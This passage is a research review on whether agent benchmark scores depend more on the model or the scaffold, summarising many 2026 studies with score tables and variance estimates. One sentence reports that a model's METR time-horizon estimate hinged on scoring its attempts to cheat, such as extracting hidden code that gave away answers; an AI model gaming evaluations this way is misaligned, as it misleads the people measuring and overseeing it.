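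A milder version of this problem can occur even when the right action is still available. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave small Qwen3 models 200 requests that needed a tool and 200 that didn't, and tested the effect of limiting their output to ten tool names or "None". The smallest model, answering English requests on a single line, chose the right tool 43.0% of the time with the limit and 16.5% without it. But it correctly declined to use a tool only 35.5% of the time with the limit, down from 59.0% without it. In a shop, the limit would lead that model to issue more of the refunds it should, but also to call more tools when it should leave the account alone.

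### Keeping a long history short

A scaffold controls what the model reads as well as what it can write. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the software bugs in SWE-bench. Each attempt had a 480-second limit.

In the control version, the model received the entire conversation at every step, and the run ended when the conversation filled the context window, even if the fix was incomplete. In the other version, the scaffold shortened old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. It left the four newest results whole and cut the others down to their beginning and end, keeping less text the older the result was. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The scaffold used fixed rules to shorten the results and did not ask a model to summarize them.

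| Context window, in tokens | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The control lost 59 solutions between the largest window and the smallest, and the revised scaffold recovered about half of them in the smallest. It gained 11 tasks over the control in the middle window, just short of statistical significance, and there was no gain in the largest. Lewis found the same pattern on 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where solutions rose from 31 to 72 in a tight window but were almost equal, at 101 and 99, in a wide one.

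Besides shortening the history, the revised scaffold detected repeated failures and prompted the model to try something else, and it corrected a few predictable problems with commands. Lewis did not test these parts separately. But they were also active in the wide window and made no visible difference to the number of solutions there, so shortening the history probably caused most of the gain.

The control also stopped when its context window was full, whereas Codex and many other agents compress the history and continue. Part of the revised scaffold's advantage in the tight window was that it could keep working, and it took about twice as many steps in total (6,517 against 3,280). Comparing it with a scaffold that summarises old messages would be a better test of the method, but Lewis leaves that for future work.

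Without any retuning, the same changes also helped other models in the tight context window, raising Devstral from 22 solutions to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25. Lewis recommends leaving them on from the start of every task, because nobody can know in advance whether a task will fill the window, and they did no measurable harm when there was plenty of room.

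## The case that the model carries most of the result

Many of the largest gains from scaffolding come from fixing something that didn't work. Forge helped small models by replacing a loop that appears to have stopped at the first error, and with the full adapter in Claw-SWE-Bench, GLM 5.1 no longer had to write patches by hand. Researchers who think the model decides the result can accept this, because their claim is about competent scaffolds, which pass on the model's requests correctly, return the results and leave room for the history. They argue that once a scaffold does these things, the model determines the score, and switching to another competent scaffold mostly changes the cost.

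Strong models seem to need little help from special tools. A model that knows several ways to edit a file doesn't depend much on which one the scaffold offers. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the 45 tasks that annotators had rated hardest in SWE-bench Verified, then altered its scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code. The model normally solved 35 or 36 tasks. It stayed within one task of that when they removed the file-editing tools, when they removed the command line instead, and when they switched to a version from a year earlier.

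### Splitting the credit on a leaderboard

Bulut estimates the two contributions with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the ability of pupils from the difficulty of exam questions. Here the agents are the pupils. If p is the chance that an agent solves a task, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

ability = model + scaffold + pair

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If a better scaffold adds 0.5 to its ability, its chance of success rises from 50% to 62%. The same 0.5 would raise a 95% chance only to 97%, so a scaffold's effect in percentage points depends on how hard the tasks are for that agent.

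The pair term is what remains after adding the separate effects of the model and the scaffold. The software company EPAM built an agent on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%. With GPT-4o, the same agent scored only 26%, though GPT-4o reached 38% or 39% in two other scaffolds. A single figure for the quality of EPAM's scaffold can't explain both results.

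Bulut then calculates how much of the variation in ability between agents comes from each term. A model share of 81% therefore means that differences between models account for 81% of the variation among the agents on the leaderboard, not that the model did 81% of the work on any bug. The share would change with a different range of models and scaffolds.

Most leaderboards are poorly suited to this calculation because the data are uncrossed. Suppose a company enters its new model only in its own scaffold, nobody else uses either, and the agent scores 75%. The model could be excellent and the scaffold mediocre, or the reverse. Moving credit from one to the other leaves the predicted score unchanged, so the data can't show how to divide it. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds contain only one model. The software still divides the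 credit for such entries, but the division comes mainly from the statistical assumptions.

Bulut's remedy was to remove every run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, and to repeat this until nothing more dropped out. The shares changed a great deal on SWE-bench Verified and hardly at all on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line:

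| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 81% is a rough estimate because it rests on ten models and ten scaffolds. Its 95% interval runs from 54% to 93%, and the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%, so the crossed SWE-bench data can't rule out the 38% that Bulut considers untrustworthy. Terminal-Bench gives firmer figures because more than half of its models appear in several scaffolds and most runs include five attempts at each task. Its intervals are 82% to 93% for the model, 4% to 14% for the scaffold and 2% to 6% for the particular pairing of the two.

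Bulut also tested whether the method could predict scores for runs left out of the calculation. In 36 SWE-bench runs, the model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs but never together. The method's predictions for these runs missed by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 for averaging the same model's other scores. On Terminal-Bench, where 102 runs had a model and a scaffold that both appeared elsewhere, the method missed by 4.1 points and the model's average by 4.9. Guessing the leaderboard average missed by 18 or 19 points on both benchmarks. Taking the scaffold into account as well as the model therefore improved predictions by less than a point on Terminal-Bench and did not improve them on SWE-bench.

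This is probably Bulut's most persuasive result, because it doesn't depend on how one interprets the shares. Even so, an error of four to seven points is enough to change the order of many agents on a leaderboard. The data are also observational, and Bulut accepts that none of the estimated effects is causal. Teams choose their models and scaffolds together, and if the best engineers tend to use the best models, some of the credit for good scaffolds will go to the models. To measure a scaffold's effect, researchers need to change the scaffold while keeping the model the same.

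### Changing only the scaffold

Liu and Han, at Shandong University, ran seven models in three scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions, specialised tools and automatic compression of the history. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. They also reran many of the agents unchanged. Most earlier comparisons didn't do this, and without it a difference between two scaffolds may just be ordinary variation between runs.

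They counted flips, meaning tasks that an agent solved in one run and failed in another. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning an agent unchanged flipped a median of 13% of outcomes. Changing the scaffold also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%. The files that agents edited followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means two attempts changed exactly the same files, reruns scored 0.80, changes of scaffold 0.79 and changes of model 0.74.

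Forty-five tasks are too few to measure small differences in score, so Liu and Han ran four of the models on 447 more, almost all the remaining tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With three pairs of scaffolds for each model, this gave 12 comparisons. In eight of them, the 90% interval for the difference in score lay entirely within five points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode with one of two Qwen models. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every query and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

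Liu and Han's results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how easily a single run can mislead. In the first run, all three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference, and Liu and Han would have reported an advantage for OpenCode if they had done only that run. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

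Three other experiments held the model fixed. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models with deepagents, which works with models from any company. Its tasks came from private codebases and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a widely used coding benchmark and ran three models on all of it in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi.

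| Study | Model | Scaffolds | Tasks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | 2 | 80 | 54.4% | 55.6% |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3 | 50 | 48% | 50% |
| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 50 | 38% | 46% |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 3 | 642 | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 3 | 642 | 96.0% | 97.7% |
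| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | 3 | 642 | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Five of the seven gaps are two points or less, but the smaller studies can't rule out larger ones. Arjmandi's 95% interval for Opus runs from a 10-point disadvantage for Anthropic's scaffold to a 7.5-point advantage. In Vats and Golev's study, one task counts for two points. Their two models differed by only four to ten points in the same scaffold, so their scores alone are weak evidence that the model matters more than the scaffold.

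The test by Dan and colleagues is much larger, though GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had little room to improve. Scores on the 51 hardest tasks suggest that this ceiling only partly explains why results were so similar across scaffolds. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of those tasks in every scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. Dan and colleagues also divided up the variation in individual results. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7% and variation from run to run for 65.0%, which left 2.65% for the model, 0.29% for the scaffold and 0.36% for the particular combination of the two. The model accounts for about 80% of that remainder, close to Bulut's 81%, although Bulut measured variation in ability, not in raw results.

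These experiments mostly measure success in single runs, but Arjmandi ran each task twice, which gives a direct but limited check on reliability. Opus solved 42.3% of tasks both times in Anthropic's scaffold and 44.9% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 46.8% both times in OpenAI's scaffold and 48.1% in deepagents. Neither model was noticeably more consistent in its own company's scaffold than in deepagents.

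### When a working scaffold still matters

An average near zero can hide larger effects in opposite directions. When Arjmandi separated the two kinds of task, Opus scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in deepagents on the 61 tasks from real codebases, but 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems. The 23.7-point difference amounts to four or five problems, and Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results, so the result needs a fresh test. GPT-5.5 did not show this pattern.

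Liu and Han found better evidence that a scaffold can reduce a model's performance. On the 447 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The model sometimes wrote a response that exceeded the maximum length for one query. Claude Code asked it to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but isn't statistically significant. A retry like Forge's would address this fault.

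With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode solved more of the 45 hard tasks than mini-SWE-agent did, with 27 in each of two runs against 21 and 20. On the larger set of tasks, the two scaffolds were less than two points apart. Liu and Han conclude that a difference between scaffolds measured with one model, or on one set of tasks, does not carry over to another.

Inkling's scores also show why a small gap near the top of a scale can matter to users. Inkling failed 8.4% of tasks in OpenCode and 15.9% in Pi. The difference is only 7.5 points, but someone who chose Pi would have had nearly twice as many failures.

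The largest loss was in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), where GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in Codex than in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. The paper tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests. None of three fuller scaffolds, including Codex and OpenHands, improved on mini-SWE-agent for any model. Of the 12 differences, five were losses and seven were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

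The paper attributes GLM-5.3-Flash's losses to the model, which broke existing tests much more often in all three fuller scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent. But the model was the same in each, so the scaffold must have contributed. The result supports the view that elaborate scaffolds add little to a score, but it counts against the stronger claim that any competent scaffold will do.

### What happens to the cost

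Changing the scaffold can change what an agent costs to run without clearly changing how many tasks it solves. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3.2 times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, and 4.0 times as much when they repeated the runs. Over the two runs it solved 41 of 90 tasks in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

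The gap varies because token use depends on the instructions the scaffold sends with every query, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest instructions but used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each extra step resent a longer history. Dan and colleagues similarly found that the gap depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold.

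Vats and Golev report a far larger gap. With both models they tested, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold (1,147,740 versus 28,142 with Qwen 3.6 Plus). Goose's figure looks too low to be a full count. Its attempts averaged 18 turns and about half succeeded, so the figure works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. The instructions and history that an agent resends each turn should alone exceed 750 tokens.

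Goose's count probably leaves out much of the text it resends. Vats and Golev say the ratio is robust because both scaffolds report totals, but they also list differences in how tokens are counted among its likely causes. Even if the ratio of 40 is accurate, the bill wouldn't necessarily be 40 times as high, because companies charge less for cached input, which is text their servers have recently processed and stored. Liu and Han put the price of cached input at about 29% of the normal rate for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

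Token counts can easily go wrong, as they did in Arjmandi's study. Some scaffolds include cached tokens in their input totals and others list them separately. Arjmandi's software added cached tokens to the total in both cases if it recognised the labels, so it could count them twice. A query with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them involving the cache, could therefore be recorded as having 1,950. Arjmandi found the error after releasing the paper and withdrew its cost ratios of 2.6 and 1.8.

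With Opus, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold, according to the corrected figures. With GPT-5.5, it cost 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. The Opus ratio is uncertain because 58 runs ended without recording their usage. It could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold incurred the missing cost.

Waiting time also differed. With Opus, deepagents reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one run in Anthropic's scaffold. Eleven of those 32 had already produced a correct fix by then. Scoring only the final code does not capture this difference, which would matter to anyone paying for the agent or waiting for it to finish.

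### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures an agent's time horizon, meaning the length of tasks (in human working time) that the agent completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. METR's scaffolds are fairly simple, and people have often suspected that the same models would perform better in commercial products. METR (2026) tested this in February by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

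METR compared Claude Code with the ReAct loop, and Codex with METR's own scaffold, Triframe. Triframe does more work than ReAct before each step. It prompts the model once for advice, several times for possible actions, and several more times to rate those actions, then carries out the highest-rated one.

METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons to test whether chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

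To check whether the products had been short of tokens, METR gave Opus in Claude Code four times the original budget, and the time horizon barely changed. Another explanation is that developers built both products for people who check in as the agent works, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes finished by offering to do more.

The comparison can miss differences that would matter in other settings. METR thought the specialised GPT-5-Codex model might do better in Codex than plain GPT-5, though probably not by more than a factor of two in time horizon. It also expected that small product changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could moderately improve the products' results. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had found no major advantage for the products either.

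METR does not treat scaffolds as interchangeable in its own work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR chooses a scaffold for each new model after trials on a small set of development tasks, and that Claude Code and Codex are among the options. METR also warns there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, which makes the comparison harder to repeat with newer models.

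In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave no comparison between Codex and other scaffolds, although OpenAI had supplied a guide to setting up Codex. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on how it scored attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that gave away the answer. The estimate rose from about 11 hours to more than 270 when these attempts counted as successes instead of failures. That much uncertainty would also make a moderate scaffold effect very hard to detect.

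### Smaller models and other kinds of work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, where a command line already gives the model a powerful and familiar tool. Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data-analysis tasks. On the spreadsheet tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than two points between scaffolds. On the data-analysis tasks, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second. These tests extend the finding to some office work, but only for one model.

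The scaffold made a large difference to one of the strongest models on ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an agent in unfamiliar environments whose rules it has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in a standard scaffold, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in another scaffold that also preserved its reasoning between queries and compressed long conversations. The second scaffold was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. Both scaffolds worked, so the 37-point gap is hard to explain as the repair of a broken scaffold.

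Small models may also need more help than the models in these experiments. Liu and Han's smallest model has 27 billion parameters, while Zambelli's main results are for a model with 8 billion. A scaffold that does nothing for Claude Opus 5 could still help a model that often writes malformed requests.

The claim also depends on what counts as a competent scaffold. A fairer test than its effect on scores is whether people already use it for real work, because if every scaffold that lowers a score is called incompetent, no experiment could disprove the claim. People do use OpenCode and Codex for real work, yet Qwen3.8-27B scored eight or nine points lower with OpenCode, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29 points lower with Codex. For programming with strong models, the evidence supports choosing the model first and expecting most established scaffolds to give similar scores, but it is still worth testing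 the chosen model in the scaffold that will run it.

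## The case that only the pair of model and scaffold can be scored

In Liu and Han's tests, one model did worse in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, while another did better in OpenCode on the hardest tasks. If a scaffold helps one model and hinders another, as these results suggest, its effect has to be measured separately for each model. A model's lead over other models may likewise disappear when the scaffold changes. On this view, a score applies only to a particular model in a particular scaffold, and it is a mistake to ask how much of it came from either.

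People who would score only pairs of model and scaffold argue that testing a scaffold with one model doesn't show how much it will help another, and that a scaffold that raises one model's score sometimes lowers another's. This claim is stronger than saying that both parts matter. Both would also matter if a good scaffold added five points to every model, but then a developer could test it with one model and predict the gain for the rest.

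### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace looked for such failures in a preregistered experiment, which means publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Five models each attempted 139 GAIA questions three times in the ReAct loop, in the three-role scaffold (planner, actor and rater), and in the scaffold that plans first and then executes. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 86 harder questions. Figures in brackets exclude runs interrupted by a software fault.

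| Model | ReAct | Three roles | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest gap within one model is 28 points, between Opus in ReAct and Opus in the three-role scaffold. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Without the faulty runs, this was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points in the same order, so the strongest Claude model was the most sensitive. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that changing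 the scaffold affects all five models equally, with or without the faulty runs.

The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began to return an error code that the company's software library couldn't read. This spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two more elaborate scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the Opus gap is 14 points. The fault occurred after the scaffold had trimmed web addresses from a long history, so the spoiled runs were probably longer than average and may have involved harder questions. Leaving them out could therefore make the elaborate scaffolds look better than they are, and the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

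ReAct also had no text editor and used a web browser instead of a search tool, so any comparison with it mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Starace switched off extended reasoning for every model to control costs, contrary to the original plan. A model that reasons at length before acting might gain less from a scaffold that makes it write a plan.

The two elaborate scaffolds had identical tools, so the comparison between them is the cleanest in the experiment. Haiku scored 20 points lower with plan-then-execute than with three roles, while Gemini scored 11 points higher, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The average change, a loss of about five points, does not match either model's result. Perhaps Haiku writes poor plans and plan-then-execute has no rater to catch the resulting errors, but Starace did not test this.

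The scaffold's effect on rankings depends heavily on whether faulty runs count as failures. If they do, GPT-5.5 and Gemini swap first place in one scaffold, and the three Claude models keep the same positions in every scaffold. If they don't, a different model ranks first in each scaffold: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus with three roles, and Gemini with plan-then-execute.

### Different routes through the same task

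CORE-Bench asks an agent to run the code behind a published paper and report one of its results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected errors in the benchmark and ran three models on the resulting 39 tasks, each in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent, its best scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved 20 in CORE-Agent, 33 in OpenCode and 37 in Codex. Reasoning settings varied between some of these runs, but GPT-5.4 used the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex.

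On one task, the model that passed changed with the scaffold. The agent had to reproduce an accuracy measure from a classification program, but in CORE-Agent the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus repaired the links and got the right answer, while GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. In Codex, where it had the data, GPT-5.4 diagnosed a crash in the program, fixed it and passed. Opus found the same fix in Claude Code but ran out of time.

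According to the logs, each model's approach also differed between scaffolds. Opus 4.6 took 3% of its answers from charts in Claude Code and 31% in CORE-Agent, while GPT-5.4 took 1% in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. Answers read from a chart passed 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly, but only 47% of the time when the agent had abandoned that code.

Agents in CORE-Agent also tended to rewrite broken code, while agents in Codex tended to repair it. Direct repairs succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, which suggests that it wasn't caused by harder tasks forcing more rewrites. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the scaffold limits which approaches an agent can take and the model determines how well the agent carries them out, so the two effects can't be cleanly separated.

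Opus 4.6 got a perfect score with CORE-Agent despite the scaffold's broken data links. Someone who thinks the model decides the result could answer that a scaffold with broken links isn't competent. But given that score, it is hard to call CORE-Agent incompetent without adding "for GPT-5.4", and having to name the model supports scoring the pair.

Another of their findings is less convincing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Choosing the best scaffold for each task in hindsight would have given both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a perfect score. Some of that improvement would come from repeated runs in a single scaffold, because the best of several attempts is nearly always better than one. Nadgir and colleagues ran repeat trials only in Codex, so their data can't show how many of the 12 differences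 came from the scaffold.

### Price and performance on a public leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests models on a range of benchmarks, often in more than one scaffold, and publishes the cost of each run. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's data on 18 models to compare the influence of models and scaffolds. The benchmark and the cost together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the name of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the name of the model.

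This comparison holds price fixed, so it answers a different question from Bulut's, even though the results look opposite. Stronger models tend to cost more, so holding price fixed removes part of their advantage. The comparison is more useful to a buyer looking for value than to someone who wants to know which part makes an agent capable. The data also favor scaffolds, because most appear on only one benchmark. The calculation can fit each of those scaffolds' effects to that one benchmark, while each model's single effect has to fit all the benchmarks.

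Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass and give caveats. They measure most scaffolds against HAL's generalist agent, in which the model acts by writing Python code. The same scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline with no tools. Most of the other scaffolds were designed for one benchmark, and may be so closely fitted to it that they would do worse elsewhere.

They found that in the most extreme cases, including some on CORE-Bench, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They equate this to two years of progress in models, because prices for a given level of performance fall roughly tenfold a year. The figure comes from curves showing the lowest price at which each scaffold reached each score. The cheapest model may differ between the curves, so a developer who keeps the same model shouldn't expect a saving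 that large.

Pair effects are strong on some benchmarks and weak on others. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis for scientific papers, the specialist scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, Hugging Face's research scaffold improved some models and harmed others. Gundlach and colleagues found about as many mixed results as uniform gains. They speculate that mixed results will become more common if companies train each model inside their own scaffold, as Anthropic could with Claude and Claude Code, but they have no direct evidence that this explains the differences seen so far.

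### Whether a ranking survives a new scaffold

A leaderboard that tests every model in one scaffold could still rank the models correctly, provided that another scaffold would put them in the same order. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far this holds for nine HAL benchmarks. Their measure of agreement between two scaffolds is

agreement = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + P + E/n)

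where M is the variation in ability between models, T is the variation in which tasks suit which models, P is the variation due to pair effects, E is everything left over, and n is the number of tasks. A scaffold that raises every model equally doesn't affect the result, because it leaves the order alone. As n grows, the formula approaches M / (M + P). If pair effects vary as much as the models do, agreement therefore settles at 0.5, however many tasks the benchmark has.

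Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, the version that Nadgir and colleagues later corrected. These estimates are rough because most benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Low agreement can result from large pair effects, but it can also arise when the models are so close in ability that small effects reorder them.

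Hardy and colleagues also calculated how reliable each benchmark's rankings are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking particular pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models in general. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.10, so money for ranking models would be better spent on testing more scaffolds than on adding tasks.

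Gundlach and colleagues, working from the same leaderboard, found that two models on GAIA had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed. On CORE-Bench, the order in CORE-Agent was even negatively correlated with the order in Claude Code, which seems to contradict Hardy and colleagues' 0.85. This is probably because the Claude Code results cover only Claude models, which are fairly similar, while Hardy and colleagues compared a much wider range. Changing the scaffold may reorder the strongest models without moving a weak one to the top.

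*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger reversals from tests of four models in four scaffolds, with four attempts at every task. On 45 software bugs, MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by 63% to 32% in OpenCode but lost by 31% to 36% in Codex. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, Kimi K2.7 beat Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 70 to 64 in OpenCode but lost by 12 to 61 in Codex.

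Kimi's collapse looks more like a fault in the connection than a lack of ability. It also scored 12 in Pi, and its best result from four attempts was barely above its average in either scaffold. Nearly all of those runs ended normally, so a developer watching for crashes would have missed the problem. In Pi, the researchers found that Kimi often planned an action in its reasoning without requesting it. This can't explain much of the loss, because runs where it didn't happen scored almost as badly.

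A scaffold's effect on an agent's conduct may also depend on the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking rules in five scaffolds. The average share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87% to 92% across scaffolds, but one Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy. The difference in scaffold effects between models fell just short of statistical significance. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 and raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67.

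### Publishing the scaffold with the score

If a score belongs to a model and scaffold together, a published score should name both. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a "Harness Card" with every result, listing the scaffold's tools, time and step limits, handling of the history, retry rules, checks, permissions and logs. The paper accepts comparisons that run all the models in one disclosed scaffold, or that run each model in several scaffolds and report how much the scores and rankings change. The second kind needs at least two models and two scaffolds.

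Supporters of this view see a single standard scaffold as only a partial solution, because its design will suit some models better than others. They agree that someone choosing an agent has no reason to separate its parts, since users always run the whole agent. But they argue that many people read leaderboards as rankings of models, and these readers need to know what else varied. *DeltaScience* (2026) adds that the label should include version numbers, which makes sense because companies update scaffolds often.

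To support their case, Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one added retries and a more selective history, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
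| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The paper reports that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, and takes this as proof that pair effects are too large to ignore. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 4.5 reversals would be expected by chance if the three models were equally good. Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold is half a point, or one success in 200 runs. The models chosen also had similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which makes reversals likely. Every model improved with each better scaffold, which is the clearest pattern in the table and supports Zambelli's view more than the case for pairs.

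None of this weakens the proposal for a Harness Card, which takes little effort to write. The card would be useful even if pair effects turned out to be tiny, because the scaffold's general effect would still distort comparisons between models tested in different scaffolds.

### How large the pair effects are

Few researchers on the other side deny that pair effects exist. They reply that the effects are usually small, so a model's average over several scaffolds still predicts most of its results. Bulut, who put the pair's share at 5%, also compared models that had run in the same two scaffolds and found that their order reversed in only 2 of 15 cases, both with small gaps.

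The table from Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Scaffolds account for nearly 90% of the variation in its nine scores, and the particular pairing of model and scaffold accounts for about 10%, which includes any variation due to chance. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) provides a better test, with five models each run in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times per task. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the pairing for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. No scaffold was best for every model, but in 18 of 20 comparisons the leading scaffold's advantage over the next best could have been due to chance.

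*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) suggests why rankings hold up better than scores. On a hard enough benchmark, it is difficult to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model past a much stronger one, and scaffolds tuned to one family of models may be a minority. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, so the pairing of a particular model and scaffold could affect scores considerably without changing the broad order.

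The reply doesn't hold everywhere. In the same calculation on the 45 software bugs in *When Agents Fail*, the model, the scaffold and the pair each account for roughly a third of the variation. Every task was attempted four times, so chance can explain only a little of the pair's share. Scores depended much more on the particular pairing than they did in Bulut's data, and nobody could have predicted Kimi's score of 12 in Codex from its scores in other scaffolds.

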